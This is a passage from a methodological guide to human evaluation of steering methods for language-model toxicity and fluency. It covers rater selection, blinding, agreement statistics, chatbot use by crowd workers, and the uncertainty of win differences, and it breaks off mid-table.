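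Human evaluations usually select test items at random, as the DExperts study did, but this isn't always the most efficient method. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, instead chose items on which the systems' outputs differed most or on which automatic scores varied most. For machine translation, ranking the systems as well as random selection did took only about 70% as many human annotations.

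Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, applied a similar idea to preference judgements. They measured how much two models' token probabilities differed on each prompt and put the most dissimilar pairs of responses first. When they compared two sizes of the model Flan-T5, the top fifth of the pairs had up to 54% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was at most 22%. When they compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, the reduction mostly disappeared. Ranking by one measure of dissimilarity cut ties by about 10%, and ranking by the other slightly increased them. The method might work well for comparing a steered model with its unsteered original, since the two are closely related, but neither study tested steering.

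Informed selection can show which method is ahead, but not by how much. The most dissimilar pairs are likely to be the ones that steering changed most, for better or worse, so a study limited to them would exaggerate how often readers notice a difference. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking over-represents pronounced differences, and they recommend using it to decide what to annotate first on a limited budget, not to exclude the rest.

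Hand-picking texts is hard to defend, because a researcher who selects "representative" ones knows which method is their own and can't know how far that affected the choice. The researcher can easily avoid this by writing down the rules for discarding a text (if it is empty, for example) before generating anything, applying them to every method, and choosing at random from the texts that remain. If a rule removes 2% of one method's texts and 15% of another's, readers need to know, because the discarded texts may be failures caused by steering.

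### Steering strength and the winner

Two intervention methods rarely have comparable strength settings, so a researcher has to decide which setting of each to compare.

| Setting | A: toxic | A: fluent | B: toxic | B: fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| Medium | 7% | 70% | 9% | 78% |
| Strong | 5% | 45% | 4% | 70% |

At the weak setting, A's text is less toxic than B's and equally fluent. At the strong setting, B's text is less toxic and more fluent. At the medium setting, the results are split. Someone who favoured either method could publish only the setting where it did better and still be reporting honest judgements.

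The numbers are easier to interpret when the methods are compared at matched fluency. If an application needs 85% of texts to be fluent, the comparison is between A's weak setting and B's weak setting, and A is better. If 70% is enough, the comparison is between A's medium setting and B's strong one, and B is better, with 4% toxic texts against 7%. Neither method is better overall, so the useful finding is the fluency level at which their order changes. A researcher can match methods on perplexity first because it is easy to compute, but two methods with equal perplexity may not read equally well, so a small pilot with human raters is a better check.

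Testing a range of strengths shows the whole pattern but requires many more ratings. Three settings of two methods, each compared with the unsteered model, make six pairings. With 240 pairs of texts per pairing and three raters per pair, as in the DExperts study, that is 4,320 answers to each question. If the budget allows only one setting per method, the researcher should choose it on prompts that the final study doesn't use. If the researcher instead tries ten strengths on the test prompts and keeps the best one, its high score will be partly due to luck. Han and colleagues chose their setting on a separate development set, based on the balance between fluency and task performance.

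Tuning each method with equal effort also matters. Liu and colleagues plotted toxicity against fluency for DExperts over a range of strengths on 1,000 prompts. For PPLM they tried values of two settings on 20 prompts, so toxicity probability could only move in steps of 5 percentage points. For GeDi they kept the settings its developers recommend. They tested PPLM on so few prompts because it needed about 25 seconds per continuation on their hardware, compared with a third of a second for DExperts. It was also too slow for them to repeat the search for sentiment, so its extreme perplexity in that experiment may be partly due to settings chosen for a different task.

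### Baselines, length and endings

Every comparison needs to include the unsteered model. If raters find the text from two steering methods equally toxic, both methods may have worked or neither may have, and the only way to find out is to compare their text with the unsteered model's.

The other important baseline is prompting, where the same model gets a written instruction, such as a request to continue politely, and no other intervention. If prompting works as well as steering, a developer has little reason to add steering. Han and colleagues include a prompted model in their automatic results, with a toxicity probability of 0.172 and a perplexity of 55.1. However, they prompted T5 and steered GPT-2, so the figures mix the effect of prompting with the difference between the models. They also left the prompted model out of their human comparisons. Instructions may do little for a model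 like GPT-2, which wasn't trained to follow them, but for current chat models prompting is a strong alternative to steering.

The remaining generation settings should be identical wherever possible. Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling for all methods, drawing each token from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. But they ran GeDi with its recommended repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, and ran PPLM without one. Raters who preferred DExperts' fluency to GeDi's may have been reacting partly to the penalty. A researcher can run GeDi with and without it to find out.

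Longer texts are more likely to contain something toxic. If 20 tokens of GPT-2 text have a 2.9% chance of being toxic, and the next 20 have the same chance independently, all 40 tokens have a 5.7% chance of containing something toxic. A method that produces shorter texts would appear safer for that reason alone.

A limit of 20 tokens equalises length but cuts sentences off. One of the PPLM continuations printed by Liu and colleagues ends at "Kimberly Tur", in the middle of a surname. Raters may mark that as bad writing, or be unable to tell what the sentence was going to say. If both texts stop abruptly, both ratings probably suffer about equally, but a method that tends to write short, complete sentences would have an advantage in fluency ratings. The researcher can let each model finish its sentence up to a higher limit, though the lengths will then differ, or trim both texts back to the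 last full stop, which sometimes leaves nothing. The simplest option is to end each unfinished text with an ellipsis and tell raters that the software stopped it there.

### Left-right order and hidden labels

Some raters favour the text on the left when they have no opinion. Suppose that 100 raters would give 20 votes to method A, 10 to method B and 70 ties, but ten of those who would have chosen a tie click on the left-hand text instead. If A is always on the left, it wins 30 to 10, and its lead grows from 10 points to 20. If each method is on the left half the time, the ten clicks divide evenly and A wins 25 to 15, which keeps its lead at 10. Boubdir and colleagues randomised the positions, as did Kwak and colleagues. Liu and colleagues don't report whether they did. It is best to shuffle separately for each rater, so that the same pair appears both ways round, and to store the position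 with every answer so that the researcher can measure the bias.

Raters also shouldn't know which text came from the steered model, because a label such as "detoxified" reveals what the researcher expects to find. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied how such expectations affect people who use a language model. They recruited 162 participants in the United States and gave each one of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Beforehand, each participant saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a stronger model for another third ("oversold"), and a weaker model for the rest ("undersold").

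Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. They rated its usefulness and ease of use on a 5-point scale, and its intelligence on a 7-point scale, before and after the session. These were the average ratings before anyone had used it:

| Description | Usefulness and ease (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
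|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Before the tasks, the differences between the oversold and undersold groups were statistically significant on both scales, which is unsurprising because participants had only the description to go on. After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, so the gap narrowed but did not close. The paper's main text gives no significance test for the remaining gap, so the evidence that the description's effect lasted after actual use is weaker than the title suggests.

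GPT-5 scored the quality of the finished work against a fixed set of criteria. Each step up in the model's actual tier raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in how the page presented the model, from undersold to accurate to oversold, had an estimated effect of 0.14, which was not distinguishable from zero. The quality of a participant's work didn't predict how their ratings changed, but whether the model had met their expectations was a good predictor, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two scales. The quality scores are noisy, as GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with human scores, roughly the same as human scorers had with each other.

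Morabito and colleagues conclude that user evaluations need to either hide the models' identities or measure what each user expected. Their participants held conversations and rated a whole model, so the effect may differ in size, or even direction, for someone comparing two sentences. A "detoxified" label could make raters more generous, or it could make them less forgiving of one rude word, much as participants who had been led to expect too much lowered their ratings. Removing the label takes less work than finding out which would happen.

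Any label showing which text was steered should be removed from everything a rater might see, including file names and the instructions. Even then, raters may recognise a strongly steered text, for instance because it repeats cheerful words. Morabito and colleagues leave open how much blinding achieves when people can recognise a model from its output. A researcher can find out how often that happens by asking raters, after their last judgement, to guess which text in a few pairs was steered. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding did not work.

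## Choosing the raters and measuring how far they agree

The raters in a steering study may be crowd workers, students or the researchers themselves, and each group has its own weaknesses.

Researchers who rate their own texts read closely and understand the question, but they hope for a particular result and may recognise their own method's output. They are better suited to writing test pairs than to judging comparisons. Students are usually attentive, and researchers can easily ask them about an odd answer. However, they tend to be similar in age and education, and they may want to please the person who recruited them. In a study with only four student raters, such as Han and colleagues', a student who calls almost everything a tie supplies a quarter of the data.

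Crowd workers are more varied and available by the hundred, but nobody watches them work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a pilot survey in person with 88 student volunteers before moving online. Unlike the students, many online workers browsed other websites partway through the survey.

### What untrained readers notice

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested how well untrained crowd workers can tell machine-written text from human writing. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five passages of about 100 words or more and rated each one on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The passages were stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and some by either GPT-2 XL or the much larger GPT-3. Another 1,170 workers did the GPT-3 task after brief training. Guessing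 would give 50% accuracy.

| Machine texts from | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 57.9% |
| GPT-3 | None | 49.9% |
| GPT-3 | Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| GPT-3 | Three practice texts with explained answers | 55% |
| GPT-3 | Three practice pairs, one human and one machine text | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement, and only when Clark and colleagues pooled the three kinds of passage.

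Identifying the author is a different task from judging toxicity or fluency, and even careful readers would have failed at it if GPT-3's passages had no visible flaws. The workers' explanations are more relevant to steering studies. In a sample of 150 from the untrained GPT-3 group, 47% of the points were about form, such as spelling and style, and 25% were about content. After the practice texts, the shares were 32.5% and 50%. Untrained raters may overlook a steered sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense after its prompt. A few practice pairs with explained answers seem worth the added time, provided they don't all come from one method.

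Office workers also paid attention to form in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 57 employees of one multinational company judged answers that a small "mitigator" model had rewritten to remove harmful content, first alone and then beside the original answer. In written comments and 17 interviews, participants said that typos and punctuation errors made an answer seem less credible and competent. The paper gives no figure for this effect. A steering study could measure it by adding one typo to a text for half of its raters and comparing the two groups' judgements.

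### Raters' identity and beliefs

Participants in that study preferred the rewritten answer in 66.8% of comparisons. According to the abstract, native language, experience with AI and familiarity with annotation significantly influenced evaluations, but the detailed results are narrower, with no trait significantly predicting the overall preference.

On the fairness question, participants chose the rewritten answer 88% of the time, and their choices varied with first language and location. Candello and colleagues write that non-native speakers of English were 85% less likely to choose it. This figure must refer to odds, because a probability 85% lower could not produce an average of 88%. If the odds were 85% lower, native speakers chose the rewritten answer about 96% of the time and non-native speakers about 77%.

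Annotation experience seemed to matter for relevance, but only six participants had any. The paper's table also lists 420 choices for those six, although each participant made only 12.

The topic had a much larger effect than any of these traits. The study used three examples to test whether the rewriting had removed the harm. Participants chose the rewritten answer 90% of the time on self-defence, 98% on moral values and 9% on patriotism. Nearly all participants agreed on each example, but the average of 66% looks like a mild preference.

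The main evidence that toxicity judgements depend on the reader comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 641 American workers rated the same 15 social media posts and then answered questions about their own attitudes. Five posts contained swearing aimed at nobody, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people.

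Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Offensiveness ratings also correlated with conservative politics (−0.37) and with the belief that hate speech does harm (+0.45). Race made less difference, with Black workers giving these posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale and white workers 3.59.

Conservative workers rated the posts in African American English and those with swearing as more toxic than other workers did, so they were not simply more lenient about everything. In a second study, with 173 workers and 571 posts, workers with racist beliefs again tended to give prejudiced posts lower ratings.

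A rater's trait can also have opposite effects on different texts. Women in Sap and colleagues' first study rated the prejudiced posts as more offensive than men did. But *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) cites an earlier analysis in which women gave Wikipedia comments lower toxicity ratings than men did.

Pairwise comparison cancels out a rater's general strictness, but raters can still disagree about what is offensive. If a steering method suppresses only swearwords, its continuation might politely insult an ethnic group while the other swears about the weather. Raters who mind vulgarity most would prefer the steered continuation, and those who mind prejudice most would prefer the other. In their second study, Sap and colleagues assigned each post two white conservative, two white liberal and two Black raters. A steering study could assign raters the same way and report the win difference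 for each group.

### Cohen's kappa and rare categories

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Some of it would occur even if neither rater read the texts, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = Σ p₁(c) × p₂(c)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and p₁(c) is the share of items to which the first rater gives answer c. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

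Take 100 texts that two raters label toxic or non-toxic:

| Both say non-toxic | Only rater 1 flags | Only rater 2 flags | Both flag | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 90 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 94% | 0.54 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |

In the top row, each rater flags 5% of the texts, so

pₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

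The raters agree on 90 texts out of 100, but two people who each flagged five texts at random would agree on about as many. The low kappa reflects the fact that these raters flagged none of the same texts as toxic. It doesn't prove they were careless, because it is based on only ten flags. Four shared flags, as in the middle row, would raise it to 0.54.

Steering studies with non-toxic prompts are often in this position. Adding riskier prompts can raise kappa without any change in the raters, so kappas from studies with different texts are hard to compare. It helps to publish the counts and to calculate agreement separately for each label:

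2 × both / (2 × both + only rater 1 + only rater 2)

For the top row, this gives 180/190, or 95%, for "non-toxic" and 0% for "toxic".

### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to m raters per item, who need not be the same people each time. For item i, let n(i, c) be the number of raters who gave answer c. The share of rater pairs who agree on that item is

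P(i) = Σ n(i, c) × (n(i, c) − 1) / (m(m − 1))

With three raters, P(i) is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if only two do and 0 if none do. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share of the ratings. Kappa has the same form as before, with the average of P(i) in place of pₒ.

Suppose three raters say which continuation is less toxic in four comparisons:

| Comparison | Answers | P(i) |
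|---|---|---|
| 1 | tie, tie, tie | 1 |
| 2 | tie, tie, A | 1/3 |
| 3 | A, A, B | 1/3 |
| 4 | A, B, tie | 0 |

The average of P(i) is 0.417. Of the twelve answers, six are ties, four are A and two are B, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.333² + 0.167² = 0.389. That gives κ = (0.417 − 0.389) / (1 − 0.389) ≈ 0.05, so these raters agree barely more than they would by chance.

In their steering study, Zheng and colleagues had three workers judge each comparison and obtained Fleiss' kappas of 0.44 for fluency and 0.47 for topicality. They describe values between 0.2 and 0.6 as fair or moderate. About 59% of the fluency answers were ties, and the rest were split almost evenly between their method and its rivals. With those shares, a kappa of 0.44 means two raters gave the same answer about 68% of the time. The raters could see differences in fluency within individual pairs, even though neither the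 method nor its rivals were more fluent on average.

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two answers to the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two answers in the whole data set. Alpha can still be calculated when answers are missing, which is useful when workers leave early. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. If any two different answers are 1 apart, the four comparisons above give Dₒ = 0.583, Dₑ = 0.667 and α = 0.13. If the answers are coded as −1 for A, 0 for a tie and 1 for B, and the distance is the squared difference, then A against B counts four times as much as A against a tie. Alpha falls to −0.29 because raters chose opposite sides on two of the four items. The squared version suits preference judgements better because a tie is between A and B, but researchers need to report which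 version they used.

### Reasons for disagreement

Clark and colleagues found alphas between 0.03 and 0.10 for GPT-2 passages and between 0.00 and 0.05 for GPT-3 passages. Workers may have been guessing because they saw no difference between human and machine text, or they may have been looking for different things. They cited formality and spelling errors as signs of both human and machine writing. In one repeat of the DExperts evaluation, raters agreed with each other at 0.13 and with their own earlier answers at 0.46.

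Low agreement can come from careless raters, a vague question, texts that hardly differ, or differences of taste. Three additions to a study help tell these causes apart. The first is check items, which are pairs with one defensible answer, such as a direct insult beside a harmless remark. The second is repeated items, which are pairs that the same rater sees again later, ideally with left and right swapped. The third is a larger group of raters, perhaps 30 instead of 3, who judge a small subset of the pairs.

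| Cause | Check items | Repeated items | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | Many fail | Answers change | Answers scatter, even on obvious pairs |
| Vague question | Most pass | Raters may each keep to their own reading | A split that shrinks when the wording is clearer |
| Texts hardly differ | Most pass | Ties, or answers that change | Mostly ties, or an even split |
| Difference of taste | Most pass | Answers stay the same | A split that remains, often along lines of belief or background |

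Suppose 30 raters split 15 to 15 over which of two texts is more toxic. If about half of them change their answer when they see the pair again, they probably had no real opinion. If almost nobody does, the disagreement is real, and the researcher can ask for reasons. If half of them say that swearing about a late bus isn't toxic because it attacks nobody, the researcher should state in the instructions whether swearing counts. If they agree on what the text means but differ over how offensive it is, rewording the instructions won't help.

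Several check items work much better than one. A rater who clicks at random among A, B and tie passes a single item a third of the time, but passes at least four out of five only 4.5% of the time.

Random clicking and differences of taste affect the result differently. If 20% of raters click at random, a true win difference of 10 points shrinks to about 8, because only the other 80% contribute to it. Agreement falls more, because only 64% of rater pairs consist of two careful people. A study with low agreement can therefore still find the right winner if it has enough judgements. When raters differ in taste, adding more from the same pool gives a more precise estimate of that pool's preference, but another population may still prefer the other method.

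### Agreement that comes from a chatbot

High agreement can also be misleading. If two raters paste every pair into the same chatbot, they will probably agree often, but their answers will be weak evidence of what human readers prefer.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how often workers use ChatGPT to complete studies on Prolific, a platform for research participants. They matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 study submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1.0% of submissions. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so studies without free text are affected too. The true rate could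 be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services.

Estimates are much higher for tasks that suit a chatbot. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, about a third of Prolific workers appeared to use a chatbot to summarise scientific abstracts. Choosing between two texts takes less effort than writing a summary, so the 1% figure is probably the better guide for a preference study on Prolific.

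Language model use looks more common among participants on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on both platforms in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected language model use in at least one written answer from under 10% of Prolific participants and over 80% of Mechanical Turk participants, though they could not confirm individual cases. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a 2026 study of several platforms in which only Mechanical Turk had troubling results, with chatbots appearing to have completed 16% of its data. The DExperts evaluation dates from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, so repeating it on Mechanical Turk today would draw on raters who work differently.

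A model's suggestions can shift people's subjective answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators. Those who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them, and the overall distribution of labels moved towards the model's. If raters in a steering study did this, using their answers to check an LLM judge would be circular.

Tools that detect machine-written prose cannot check ratings recorded as clicks, because there is no prose to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares raters' answers with one another. The researcher gets a language model's answer for every item and groups the items by that answer. Within each group, a rater's score is how often their answer matches another rater's answer to the same item, minus how often it matches that rater's answer to a different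 item. People who read the texts should match more often on the same item. Someone who copies the model gives the same answer throughout the group, so the two rates are about equal and the score is about zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated cheating, and it is less reliable at detecting raters who mix their own judgement with the model's in complicated ways. Honest raters would also score near zero if the texts hardly differed, so a low score is a reason to look more closely but not enough to exclude someone.

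### Screening, pay and offensive text

Researchers often admit only workers whose past submissions were nearly all approved. Clark and colleagues required an approval rate above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks, but still excluded 445 people (18.6%), mostly for explanations that were copied, vague or inconsistent with their ratings. Approval rates don't help screen out chatbot use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of chatbot-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They approved all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

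It is easy to ask raters directly not to use AI. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to and suspected none of them of using it. In the summarising study, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%, but asking people to use their "own words" had no clear effect. Disabling copy and paste may make answers worse, as happened when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. They recommend recording keystrokes and paste events instead, and participants should know about this recording before they consent.

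Completion time is also informative when raters only click on answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed answers from language models, 64% mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. Fast completion can equally indicate a careless person, and researchers quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* consider carelessness the bigger problem.

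Screening can also remove honest opinions. Dropping everyone who often disagrees with the majority raises agreement, but it excludes people with minority tastes. The same problem arises if a check item is a politely prejudiced remark, since some of Sap and colleagues' raters sincerely found such remarks inoffensive. Check items should have answers so obvious that they don't depend on taste, and the researcher should fix the exclusion rule before seeing which method is ahead.

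Paying raters per pair rewards speed. At 11 cents a pair, a rater who spends 40 seconds on each pair earns about $10 an hour, while one who clicks after 10 seconds earns about $40. Clark and colleagues aimed for $10 an hour and raised the fee from $1.25 to $1.75 or $2.25 when training gave raters more to read. A bonus for passing check items would give raters a reason to slow down, and a limit on pairs per rater keeps one careless person from supplying much of the data. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI, which protects honest raters whose answers merely look odd.

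Raters need to know, before they agree to take part, that they may read slurs, threats or sexual content. Clark and colleagues warned theirs that the models could produce harmful language. Such warnings can change who takes part. If 20 of 100 recruits are especially sensitive to slurs and half of them leave, the sensitive group falls from 20% of the raters to 11%. The study will then underestimate how much readers in general mind toxic text. Short sessions and the option to skip a pair without losing pay should keep more of these people in the study. The researcher should record every skip and departure, because people are most likely to leave at the most toxic pairs.

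## Computing the result, its uncertainty and the number of judgements needed

If pA and pB are the shares of all judgements that favour methods A and B, the win difference is

d = pA − pB

To see how far chance could move d, score each judgement +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for a tie. The average score is d. The average squared score is pA + pB, because +1 and −1 both square to 1, so the variance of a single score is pA + pB − d². For n independent judgements, the standard error is

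SE = √( (pA + pB − d²) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval runs from d − 1.96 × SE to d + 1.96 × SE. Over many repeats of a study, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

Each pairing in the DExperts study has 720 judgements. Against GPT-2, raters favoured DExperts on toxicity in 21% and GPT-2 in 11%, so d is 0.10 and SE is √(0.31/720) ≈ 0.021. These are the intervals for all four toxicity results:

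| DExperts compared with | d | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| PPLM | 0.09 | 0.022 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| GeDi | 0.04 | 0.022 | −0.00 to 0.08 |
| DAPT | 0.03 | 0.021 | −0.01 to 0.07 |

Liu and colleagues wrote that raters chose DExperts as less toxic more often than they chose any baseline. That is true of the answers collected, but they reported no interval or significance test, and two of the four leads are small enough to be chance. The GeDi result is borderline. The published shares are whole percentages, so each d could be off by up to a point, and if the lead over GeDi were 5 points, its interval would just exclude zero.

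### Judgements that share a prompt or a rater

Three raters judged each pair of texts, and two pairs came from each prompt, so a slur in one text can sway several judgements. The 720 judgements are therefore not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements in a group, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements from the same group. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information. For the toxicity comparison with GPT-2, there are six judgements per prompt:

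| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 0.13 | 1.65 | 436 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 288 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 1 | 6 | 120 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The last row is the extreme case, in which all six answers on a prompt are identical, so the effective sample size is only 120, the number of prompts. Real raters disagree too much for this to happen. One repeat of the study found agreement of 0.13 between raters, and if ρ is near that value, the lead over GPT-2 holds.

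Raters are a second source of correlation, because a liking for one method's style could affect every answer a rater gives. According to González-Corbelle and colleagues, the Mechanical Turk workers in the original study could choose how many comparisons to do. Suppose 30 workers had supplied the 720 judgements, 24 each, and any two answers from the same worker had a correlation of 0.05. The design effect would be 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15, which is larger than the design effect from a correlation of 0.13 within prompts.

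Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how badly this can mislead. They had 60 crowd workers rate the coherence and repetitiveness of machine-written summaries, and used the ratings to estimate how much raters and documents vary. They then simulated studies of systems that were equally good on average, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. A standard test should find a false difference in 5% of such studies. It found one in about 40% of them when the same three people judged every summary, and in about 8% when the judgements were divided among 60 people.

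Readers often can't tell which of these situations applies to a study, since "three judgements per text" could mean three annotators in total or three hundred. Of the 95 summarisation studies that Steen and Markert surveyed, only 26 fully described how the work was divided among annotators.

Steen and Markert also found that, for a fixed budget, collecting one judgement per text gives more power to compare systems than collecting several. In the DExperts design, this would mean using 720 prompts with one judgement each instead of 120 prompts with six. If ρ is 0.13, collecting six judgements per prompt reduces the effective sample size from 720 to 436, a loss that the one-judgement design would avoid. The researcher would still need several raters per pair on a small subset to measure agreement.

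*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends more workers per item, which seems to conflict with this advice. But in its simulations every worker rates every item, so adding workers also adds judgements. It doesn't test how best to divide a fixed number of judgements among items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) tests this in simulations of a related task, comparing two models' answers with human ones. More items with fewer ratings each worked better when the measure was how often one model beat the other, while more ratings per item worked better when it was the average size of the error. A win difference resembles the first measure, so spreading judgements over many prompts looks like the better choice for a steering study.

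### Resampling and mixed-effects models

With the individual answers, a researcher doesn't have to guess ρ. Bootstrap resampling estimates the uncertainty from the data:

1. Draw 120 prompts at random from the study's 120, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all six judgements for each drawn prompt and calculate d.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

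Because each prompt's judgements stay together, the interval widens if they are correlated. Drawing single judgements at random would break up the groups and again make the interval too narrow.

When every prompt has the same number of judgements, a shortcut is to calculate one d for each prompt and treat the 120 values as the data, which gives nearly the same answer. If their standard deviation were 0.35, the standard error would be 0.35/√120 ≈ 0.032, about one and a half times the figure in the first table.

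Neither calculation accounts for raters who judge many prompts. Steen and Markert suggest dividing the study into blocks, each with its own texts and raters, and averaging within each block. González-Corbelle and colleagues came close to this design by accident. Their repeat study split the 960 comparisons into 30 questionnaires of 32, each with three new raters, but assigned the comparisons at random, so questionnaires could share prompts. If each questionnaire had contained all eight comparisons for four prompts, the study would have had 30 independent blocks, and a simple t-test on the 30 block averages would have been valid. But raters would have read the same prompt eight times and might have started to recognise text from DExperts.

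A mixed-effects logistic model handles both kinds of grouping without special planning. For judgements that are not ties, it can take the form

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = β + u(prompt) + v(rater)

β is the overall lean towards A, and β = 0 means no preference. A β of 0.405 corresponds to a 60:40 split on a typical prompt with a typical rater, because log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The term u shifts the odds up or down for each prompt, and v does the same for each rater. The model assumes that both come from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how wide those distributions are. If raters differ greatly in which method they like, v has a wide distribution and the interval around β widens to match.

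An ordered version of the model keeps the ties by placing B, tie and A in sequence along a line and estimating the two points where one answer changes to the next. Steen and Markert used such a model for their seven-point ratings. It doesn't solve the problem of having only four raters, though, because four people give almost no information about how much raters in general differ.

Researchers who switch to these methods can expect higher p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods being compared were equal.) *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found higher p-values when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items. For its toxicity dataset, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20.

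### Ties in the analysis

The toxicity comparison with GPT-2 had 69% ties. Here is the same result under five treatments, assuming independent judgements:

| Treatment of ties | Result for DExperts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | Win difference of 10 points | 6 to 14 points |
| Drop | 66% of about 230 decisive votes | 59% to 72% |
| Half a win to each side | 55% of 720 votes | 53% to 57% |
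| Half a win to each side, with the wrong formula | 55% of 720 votes | 51% to 59% |
| Davidson's model | Strength ratio of 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

Dropping the ties barely changes the evidence that a preference exists. In the first two rows, the results are 4.8 and 4.7 standard errors from equality. Ties contain no evidence about which method is ahead, so the sign test, a standard test for paired data, leaves them out. In an example from *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, 30 patients improve on a painkiller, 15 get worse and 5 stay the same, and the test uses only the 45 whose condition changed.

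The fourth row shows an easy mistake to make. A researcher who counts each tie as half a win has 396 "wins" out of 720 and may enter those numbers into a calculator for percentages. The calculator's formula is for whole votes, which vary more than half-votes do, so the resulting interval is almost twice as wide as it should be.

Davidson's model, from 1970, gives each method a strength π and adds one number ν for how readily raters call a tie:

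P(A) : P(tie) : P(B) = πA : ν√(πA πB) : πB

With only two methods, πA/πB is 21/11 ≈ 1.9, the same ratio as after dropping the ties, and ν is about 4.5. An older model by Rao and Kupper, which assumes that raters report a difference only when it passes a threshold, gives a ratio of about 1.5 from the same shares. Both models reproduce the data exactly, so a strength ratio means little unless the report names the model used.

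It is less clear whether modelling ties is worth the trouble. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) quotes Rao and Kupper's objection that a model without ties wastes some of the information in the data. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model with simpler treatments, including dropping ties and splitting them. Unexpectedly, Davidson's model fitted clearly worse. That study compared machine-learning algorithms and used a threshold on their scores to define ties, so the result may not hold for human raters.

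Offering a tie option can also bias the estimate. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who chose "no preference" whenever a difference was small. Splitting those votes narrowed the intervals but underestimated the true differences. The guide therefore advises users of its software, which can't model ties, not to offer the option. The simulated differences were real but small, so the advice seems less relevant to toxicity after harmless prompts.

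### Twelve comparisons at once

The DExperts study compared four baselines on three questions. If all twelve true differences were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. These are the p-values from the published shares, again treating judgements as independent:

| Compared with | Less toxic | More fluent | More topical |
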